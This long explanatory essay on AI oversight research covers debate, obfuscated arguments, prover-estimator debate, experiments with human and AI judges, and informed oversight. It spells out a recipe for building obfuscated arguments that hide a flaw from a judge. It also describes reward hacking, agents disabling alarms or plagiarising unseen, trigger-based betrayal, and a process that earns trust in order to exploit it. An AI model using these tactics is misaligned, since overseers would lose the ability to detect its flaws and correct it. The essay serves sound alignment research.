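Suppose the first debater claims that the metro plan is safe and gives ten subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks the subclaim that looks most likely to be false. The first debater supports that one with ten more, and the opponent picks again. After six rounds they reach something small enough for the judge to check, such as whether the plan records a radio test. The full tree would contain 1,111,111 claims, and the judge has followed one path of seven. If the last claim is true, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree, because an opponent who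 knew of a flaw elsewhere would have chosen the path to it instead.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that one function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the company is running. A human can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the change.

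If this worked in general, it would weaken the premise that checking individual steps can't settle whether the whole is sound. Checking a single step would be enough if an opponent with a strong reason to find the flaw had chosen that step, but the opponent has to be able to find the flaw.

### The physics debates

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, worked with Paul Christiano and several colleagues to test debate, using people in place of the AI systems. Barnes and Christiano reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

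The judges came from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies. The first ones often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly, so the team began requiring new judges to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This produced judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the team made them state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others used a vague phrase early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for this was *cross-examination*, in which the opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater what the phrase meant. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. (Nobody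 can copy a person, so a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer instead.)

The team found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, without knowing which step it is.

The team drew some of these arguments as trees. Each node contained a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the nodes below it contained subquestions whose dishonest answers were supposed to together support the dishonest answer above. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake except by going through every node. At the early branches, they couldn't even tell which half of the tree contained it.

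Honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (nearly 100% against 96%). A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

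Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and another who says it probably contains one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost certainly correct in an obfuscated one.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes and Christiano worried that the judge might not be able to follow the reasons for suspicion. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to justify this step by step.

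The evidence is limited to a small set of physics problems, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments. But the problem came up while people were trying to win debates in ordinary language, not looking for a theoretical weakness, so it may also come up when developers train AI systems to win such debates.

### The RSA-2048 example

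Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. There is no known efficient way to find the two primes on an ordinary computer, but it is easy to show that the number isn't prime.

A smaller number shows how this is possible. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Practical tests refine this idea and work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

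Now suppose two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does, and gives the result of such a test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X for which a factor seems about as likely to be below X as above it, and claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

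At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take only about 1,000 correct answers.

If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range in two, 20 rounds produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. An opponent who picks at random has at most about a 1 in 500,000 chance of reaching one of these. Even then, the range would be far too large for anybody to search, so the debate would have to continue.

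The dishonest debater can also claim that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it's impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard, while checking a proof about a primality test is much easier. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore much better evidence that it is correct than failing to find one in the claims about ranges. In the physics debates, nobody found such a clear difference to show the judge.

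### How to construct an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. A debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way.

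A dishonest debater defending the metro plan could claim that the radio reaches every worker in the tunnels. That claim is very likely to be true if the plan is safe, and might well be true even if the plan is unsafe for some other reason. The next subclaim might be that the tunnel walls don't block the signal near the junctions, and so on.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent subclaims of this kind. The chance that all ten are true is

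(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true is therefore almost certainly flawed, even though each subclaim on its own is as likely to be true as false. At least one subclaim will be true in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and whenever the debate reaches a true one, the dishonest debater only has to defend a true statement.

Formal logic offers a cleaner version in which the flaw becomes harder to find with every round. To defend a claim P, the debater picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

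- (a) If B is true, then P is true.
- (b) If (a) is true, then P is true.

Together these imply P. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives three cases.

| | Claim (a) | Claim (b) |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | True | True |
| P is false and B is true | False | True |
| P is false and B is false | True | False |

If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether B is true can only guess which. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using new unrelated statements. If P is false, exactly one of the 1,048,576 claims that exist after 20 rounds is false.

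Spot checks are very unlikely to find the flaw. As with a single fatal mistake in the large metro tree, 1,000 random checks have only about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, and an auditor would have to check half of the claims to have an even chance. Asking several workers to answer each question can remove chance errors, but it doesn't help when none of them can work out the answer.

Spot checks work on arguments that would stay sound despite a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, 1,000 random checks will find a mistake in an unsound argument more than 99.99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believe many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

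### Debaters with limited computing power

The original hope had mathematical support. Complexity theory groups problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. *Polynomial* growth, such as the square of the problem's size, is usually considered manageable. If the growth is *exponential*, each small addition to the problem multiplies the work, which soon becomes impossible to complete. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

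PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a manageable amount of memory, though solving them may take exponentially long. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game. If there are always ten possible moves and the game lasts 40 moves, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to play it. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. For the board game, the debaters play a single game of 40 moves, and if both play perfectly, the winner is the debater who was right.

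Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the result to a larger class of problems called NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that can be checked step by step, but the proof may be exponentially long, so nobody could write it down. A debater can still answer questions about any part of it, and separate copies of a debater who is making the proof up will eventually contradict each other.

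Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An opponent with unlimited power would factor RSA-2048 and name the range that contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have such power, but they hoped that AI systems would have ways of representing problems that let them find their way through enormous arguments. They now consider that hope too optimistic.

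They think people can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur) if the debaters are limited to P. In MA, Merlin writes out a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices if he likes. Theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE. The judge can still learn the answers to hard problems, but only when the debaters could have written out the full argument. Following one path through an argument too long for anyone to write out no longer shows that the argument is sound.

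Barnes and Christiano add that experts can be rightly 90% confident of far more claims than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Advanced concepts may keep an expert's reasoning short. Without those concepts, the argument may be enormous, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

Barnes and Christiano suspected that obfuscated arguments might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. Both methods rely on a large tree of reasoning in which a person could follow each step, and neither ever goes through the whole tree.

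In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into subquestions the model can't answer. If a worker splits the question about RSA-2048 into a million questions about ranges, the model may answer "no factor here" every time. Nearly all of these answers are right, but a worker who combines them will wrongly conclude that the number is prime. A reply below the original post explains that workers can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it.

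An amplified overseer could therefore reach a wrong verdict even if nearly every node in its tree is correct and no worker is dishonest. Even with good evidence from elsewhere that the verdict is wrong, such as the primality test provides for RSA-2048, it might be unable to find the faulty node.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that each debater first write out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote the passage that is wrong or unsupported. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

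Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed a formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up essay, explains it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The debate then has three steps:

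1. The first debater writes out every step of carrying out the instructions, with a prediction of what a human expert would say wherever judgment is needed.
2. The opponent points to one step that is supposedly wrong, such as the decision to include a badly designed study.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgment, and decides the debate on that basis.

The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is, and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater can do exponentially more computation.

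Obfuscation fails because the opponent can check every step the first debater wrote down. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, a dishonest debater would have to write out the full search for factors, which no computer could finish. But an honest debater also has to write out every step. An AI system might answer a question quickly using patterns from vast training data, while an argument that people could follow might be too long for it to produce.

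The essay considers saving work by expanding only the steps that the opponent challenges. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Writing everything out takes a million steps, but writing the short version and expanding one step takes only 2,000. But this brings obfuscation back, because the short version may contain steps that neither debater can check, and the opponent won't know which one to challenge.

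One possible remedy is to test whether the first debater can really answer questions of the kind in its argument. The opponent could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the first debater which ranges contain the factors. Since the opponent knows the factors, it can expose a copy that only pretends to know them. But this works only when the opponent can make up such questions together with their answers, and when the copy can't tell them from the questions in the real argument. The essay describes a problem, based on a cryptographic function, where it is infeasible to produce even one suitable question with its answer. The essay also lacks a satisfactory definition of when two questions are similar enough for the test to be fair.

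### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. In their protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. They call the debater who makes the argument the *prover* and the opponent the *estimator*. In the current version, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator's probability favours the prover's answer.
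2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
3. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and works out what it would mean for the current claim. If the estimator's earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains, and if it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.
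5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this decision replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover's reward in a round is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (m − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and m is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover's guess, a, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The rounds count down to k = 0, so each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before, and the human's decision counts most.

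Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which fits with having called the main claim false. The prover picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Nine times out of ten it is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise the prover loses 0.9. The average is

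0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high gives the same average. The prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw unless it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. An honest prover that knows all ten subclaims are true gains 0.1 each time the estimator gives these probabilities.

That gain is small, so the protocol also needs a *stability* assumption. A dishonest estimator could call a true claim false and then understate the probability of each of its ten subclaims by only ten percentage points. If it repeats this at each of six levels, the error on the final claim can be as small as one in a million, and the honest prover will gain almost nothing by pointing it out. Stability limits how quickly small errors can add up. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the claim above has a probability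 of at most ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and someone claims that most do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. But if a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With six levels, this is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than picking paths at random through a tree with ten branches at every node.

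The paper proves two main results. In a debate with d levels, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim and split the question stably will earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, however dishonest, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

(chance that the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be made as small as desired by giving the estimator more computation. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly, provided it has stable arguments to offer.

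This second guarantee doesn't require stability. If the prover's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it whether or not the conclusion is true, because it can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

The estimator can still require a lot of computation, because the amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each node. By this factor alone, ten subclaims require about two million times as much computation as three. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires already having the right answers, so training would have to find such an estimator another way.

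### Whether the protocol solves the problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol, prompted a public discussion with Barnes. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title somewhat misleading.

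A judge can always reject dishonest arguments by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. The difficulty Barnes had raised was how to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post, and she pointed out that the stability assumption ruled out any proof in which every step must be correct.

She was responding to the first version of the paper, whose main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability. Three of the paper's current authors later found and corrected the error. Under the new definition, a proof that needs every step is no longer ruled out entirely, but its ρ is so high that the protocol offers little or no saving. Barnes's objection therefore still applies in practice.

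Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had written that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. They had proved that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a judge would also need to know that the evidence is independent. The protocol therefore removes the incentive to obfuscate, but some true conclusions can't be established under it.

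How serious this drawback is depends on how often important questions lack a stable argument. Barnes saw some grounds for hope, because her recipe may not work for every claim and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She would also like a protocol, which does not exist yet, that detects when debaters understand even a long, unstable argument well enough that they would know which branch contained any flaw.

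Other participants raised two more difficulties. The proof assumes the estimator has access to the same knowledge as the prover, and Irving said it wouldn't hold if the prover were a much stronger model. The prover could also exploit systematic biases in the human judge, for example by choosing claims that people tend to believe because they sound positive. Irving called this a big issue.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Marie Buhl and colleagues planned it around prover-estimator debate because a dishonest debater in older forms of debate can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Their summary still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things such a safety case needs.

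### Experiments with human and weaker AI judges

Most experiments on debate test whether it helps a judge choose the right answer, usually by comparing it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The results are useful evidence about debate, but each experiment's design determines whether an obfuscated argument could have appeared in it.

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that much of the early work used a reading test in which the judge couldn't see the text and relied on short verified quotations from the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate could beat consultancy when the text was hidden, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller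 gains on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Other research from this period found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

In the reading tests, a debater could make misleading claims, but an honest opponent with the whole text could usually look for a passage that answered them. Neither side had to search a huge tree of arguments. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since his and Barnes's early work had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

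Elasky and colleagues used a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker model as judge. The proposer answered a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, the critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Their scores, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers.

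The other two pairings showed no clear benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

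These tasks favour the critic, which can often show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails. A proposer could have written a program with a bug that the critic couldn't locate, but nobody had trained it to, and the debaters didn't split their arguments into trees. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about whether it is safe to judge a huge argument by following one path through it.

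*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

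In the main experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. The rise is encouraging, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Combining several judges' votes according to their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among weaker AI judges, accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from about 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could have been due to chance.

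Each debater had three turns of about 100 words. A debater could mislead in that space but couldn't build an argument with hundreds of steps. The models also hadn't been trained to win these debates, so they had no chance to learn to obfuscate.

Training debaters is a more demanding test because it can reward them for discovering dishonest tactics. Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. In one test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A critic's response helped this judge stay accurate, and a further reply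 from the first debater helped more. The further reply did not help a stronger judge. These debates had at most three turns, so they provide little evidence about flaws spread through a deep tree.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with a form of prover-estimator debate on the same kind of reading test as the earlier experiments. The training largely failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly close to zero or negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

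Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But their models were very small by current standards, at one to eight billion parameters, and the scores that guided training were noisy. They used shallow trees and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The result shows that the protocol can be hard to train, but leaves open whether it would stop a capable prover from hiding a flaw.

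Barnes would like future experiments to use well-trained human judges who study each debate closely, and to test whether they reach the right answer almost every time. Many current studies test only whether debate does better than some alternative, which requires a large number of cheap and therefore shallow debates. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case with Irving, suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's author would probably have used another. This would test how often debaters can find stable arguments for judgments that rest on experience.

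## Whether an overseer can know everything that the system it judges knows

The proof behind prover-estimator debate assumes that the estimator has access to the prover's knowledge. Other overseers need similar access, because an overseer may reward a bad answer if only the AI system knows that it is bad. *Informed oversight* is the problem of giving the overseer all the relevant knowledge that the judged system used.

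Amplification should make the overseer in each round more capable than the model it trains, but the overseer can still lack a particular fact that the model knows.

### Why greater ability isn't enough

Christiano's standard example is plagiarism. In the version the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives in his Alignment Newsletter, an agent has to write original literature but copies from a book. The overseer would recognise the copying at once if it had the book, but it may not be able to search every book. It therefore gives a high score to a story that the agent knows is not original.

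If an agent copies from a book it looked up while writing, a record of what it opened would expose the copying. But if it memorised the book during training, the passages are stored somewhere in the network's connections, and no such record exists. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed letting the overseer specify a set of forbidden actions. The rewards would make the agent prefer any other action to one it knows is forbidden, but the overseer would still have to think of copying as something to forbid.

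While finding an answer, an agent often learns things that nobody can recover from the answer alone. Suppose an agent fills in ten squares of a Sudoku that has many solutions, and its score should depend on whether those squares are part of a solution. If the agent solved the whole puzzle, it knows that they are. A cleverer overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it may find a different solution and still not know whether the agent's squares fit.

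The problem is more serious when an agent defends a computer network and earns a reward whenever the overseer sees no sign of an attack. The agent may find that disabling the alarms earns the same reward as stopping the attackers. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network without realising that the agent had disabled the alarms.

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so this rule would leave the agent less capable than systems whose developers were less careful. By the time amplification enabled the overseer to explain those actions, a better agent would have found others that were even harder to explain. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it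 doesn't.

Wei Dai also suggested that the agent could explain each proposal. Christiano thought explanations would help, but some of what an agent knows comes from complicated patterns in its training data, and an explanation may not be enough to reveal them to the overseer. The overseer can look at the same data, but may not learn the same things from it.

### Defining an overseer that knows enough

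In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define an overseer that is better informed than anything it judges. No overseer could meet a definition that required its estimate of every quantity to be more accurate, because even true information sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. For example, the metro operator should expect a longer delay on learning that the spare-parts depot closes on Saturday, but the engineers may not need any parts that weekend.

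Christiano instead asks whose estimates a particular person would trust. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two sets of beliefs, each of which gives an expected value for every quantity. (The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.) Let 𝔼 be the beliefs of the person deciding whom to trust. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² with respect to 𝔼 if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

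𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Φ is information about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the person's estimate of X given that information, and the right side is the estimate they then expect from 𝔼¹. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and that a finite number of approximate values from 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² would be enough to confirm it.

Suppose the operator learns that the overseer puts the chance of a radio failure at 30%, while the system it judges puts it at 70%. If the overseer's beliefs dominate the system's from her perspective, her own estimate should be 30%. She has no reason to go higher, because she expects the overseer to have taken account of whatever led the system to its 70%.

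To apply this, one has to say what each side believes. For the overseer, Christiano simply asks it questions in some fixed language, such as English, and takes its answers as its beliefs. This won't do for the judged system, which may be hiding what it knows or may not use language at all. So he considers every reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to a computation:

- If a chess program seems to be trying to win, its moves show which positions it considers good.
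- If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say that it knows the number is prime.
- If one part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, one can ascribe beliefs to that part about how the program will use the data.

A method of ascribing knowledge to a system is reasonable if the method doesn't do the difficult reasoning itself. In Shah's example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit the program with knowing that.

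One reader objected that nobody can deduce an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its behaviour without making assumptions about its mistakes. Christiano's definition doesn't require finding the one correct set of beliefs, because the overseer must compete with all the reasonable ones. Most of these will be rather crazy, but he expects crazy beliefs to be easier to beat. He acknowledges that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition.

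No single overseer could dominate every possible computation, because there can always be a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, in which A[C] judges the computation C. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, while in the practical case it can also inspect C, for example by looking inside a neural network throughout its training. In both cases, he wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C.

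The overseer A[C] *epistemically dominates* C if its answers dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to C. The family A is *ascription universal*, with respect to 𝔼 and the chosen language, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C.

### What the property would achieve

A universal overseer would answer part of the opaque overseer objection, because it would be well informed about the system it judges even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Universality would also require one kind of honesty, because the overseer's beliefs are defined as the answers it gives when asked. An overseer that noticed the plagiarism but didn't report it when asked would not count as universal.

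Shah summarises the argument that a universal overseer solves informed oversight. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is.

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of U(a).
2. The trained agent chooses a₁ over a₂, so a₁ must have the higher reward.
3. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be better than a₂.
4. People who trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and their own should expect the same.

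Christiano gives the example of a system that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the system knows that the backdoor would work, a universal overseer must know this too, and can reject the design. The system could still get lucky if it makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality means only that nobody should expect the system to have an advantage in finding attacks.

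The second step of Shah's argument assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. This may be true during training but not afterwards. Suppose an agent has learned the policy "behave well until someone factors RSA-2048". Nobody has factored that number, so the agent behaves well throughout training. The overseer knows whatever the agent currently knows, but the agent doesn't really know that it will misbehave one day. Shah describes a proposal to train a second system to search for such triggers. The second system could describe a situation in which someone has factored RSA-2048, without finding the factors itself.

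Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out a related gap in *Nuances with ascription universality*. A system might search for the best moment to betray its developers, and training might then compress the results into something like a lookup table. The table contains no search and perhaps no beliefs, so an overseer could dominate it without discovering the plan. Hubinger concluded that the definition has to include the beliefs of any systems that helped create the one being judged, which means the overseer must know everything that the entire training process knew.

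### Reasoning that nobody else can reproduce

Whether HCH is universal depends on whether a tree of explicit questions and answers can match every kind of reasoning that works. Christiano considers a program that searches for a method of predicting past events and then uses it to predict new ones. If the method makes deductions from a few assumptions, the tree can follow the deductions, see that the assumptions explain the past events well, and conclude that the assumptions are probably true.

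The overseer's task is harder if the method simulates a room atom by atom. The simulation may contain everything about Alice and Bob, who are in the room, but nothing in it is labeled as either of them. The overseer has to work out which patterns of atoms are Alice and what they imply about her. Christiano hopes that finding this connection isn't much harder than finding the simulation.

One of Christiano's examples is a method that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. It chooses the numbers that maximise a mathematical quantity while obeying a set of rules, then reads the forecast from one corner of the table. If the forecasts are good, the other numbers probably also correspond to facts about the world, but nothing in the table shows which facts. Christiano hopes a careful overseer could label the numbers in a way that explains both why they obey the rules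 and why the forecasts come true. He admits this is speculative. Computations that "just work" worry him more than agents that design other agents for reasons they could state.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a human example. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) recounts a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 of 288. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved every puzzle of this type. He said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

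Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can check such results but doubts that it can reproduce the intuitions that led to them, since he knows of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style. If an AI theorem prover worked as Ramanujan did, HCH might be unable to dominate it.

Christiano answers that a universal overseer doesn't have to reproduce an intuition and may rely on one because it works, just as people do. If the theorem prover supplies a proof, the overseer can check it, and if the prover's conjectures have nearly always been true, the overseer can give weight to the next one. The overseer has to do more only if the intuition also implies facts that nobody can test against past results.

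This answer makes the requirement much weaker than Zhu had assumed, but it leaves the difficult cases unresolved. An overseer judging a powerful system will often need to know things that past results can't confirm, such as whether the system has found a way to disable the alarms.

### How much the extra knowledge would cost

Christiano hoped that the overseer would need only a fixed multiple of the computation used by the system it judges. He wanted something like an HCH tree with a total budget of kN steps to dominate one with a budget of N steps, where k is a constant.

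Such a result could be used to protect HCH from harmful messages that spread through the tree. Christiano proposed that a tree with the larger budget look for the best argument that something has gone wrong in the smaller tree, then decide whether the argument is right. If part of the smaller tree has found a way to corrupt it, that part "knows" why the method should work, so a universal checker would know too.

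Shah explains the advantage of asking a yes-or-no question here. Suppose a tree with a budget of N goes wrong with probability ε, whatever the question, and a check with k times the budget goes wrong with probability kε. A majority vote among three checks then fails with a probability of roughly

(kε)².

If k is 10 and ε is one in 10,000, the result is about one in a million, provided that the checks fail independently.

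Wei Dai questioned the budget in a comment on Zhu's essay. He guessed that HCH would have to work out how and why the theorem prover succeeds, and then reason in the same way. This could require new theory, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He saw no reason why the number of steps needed should grow only in proportion to N. If it grew with N², for instance, understanding a computation of a million steps would take a trillion steps, while a budget of kN with k = 10 would allow only ten million. For any fixed k, some computations would be too large for the overseer to understand.

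Another commenter suggested that the checker could flag any computation it couldn't understand within kN steps. This would be safer, but the overseer would have to reject much useful reasoning along with the dangerous kind. The commenter didn't think Christiano was defending this weaker version.

Wei Dai later compared informed oversight to reverse engineering in general. If an overseer must fully understand a model in order to train it, then training looks like a slow way of programming by hand that probably couldn't compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only what the model knows, not everything about how it works. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting it is much easier than designing it by hand.

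The reply shows only that the overhead can be small for simple models. Christiano offered no proof that it stays within a constant factor for a theorem prover with Ramanujan's intuition.

### A process that tells the truth to earn trust

Christiano allows the use of an intuition "because it works", but he also describes an exception. Suppose a process P makes true statements to earn people's trust, but plans to exploit that trust later. Its perfect record is the only reason to rely on it. To epistemically dominate P, an overseer would have to know about something that happens inside P and never shows in its output.

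Wei Dai pressed him on this case. Consider two hypotheses:

- G: P's statements are true.
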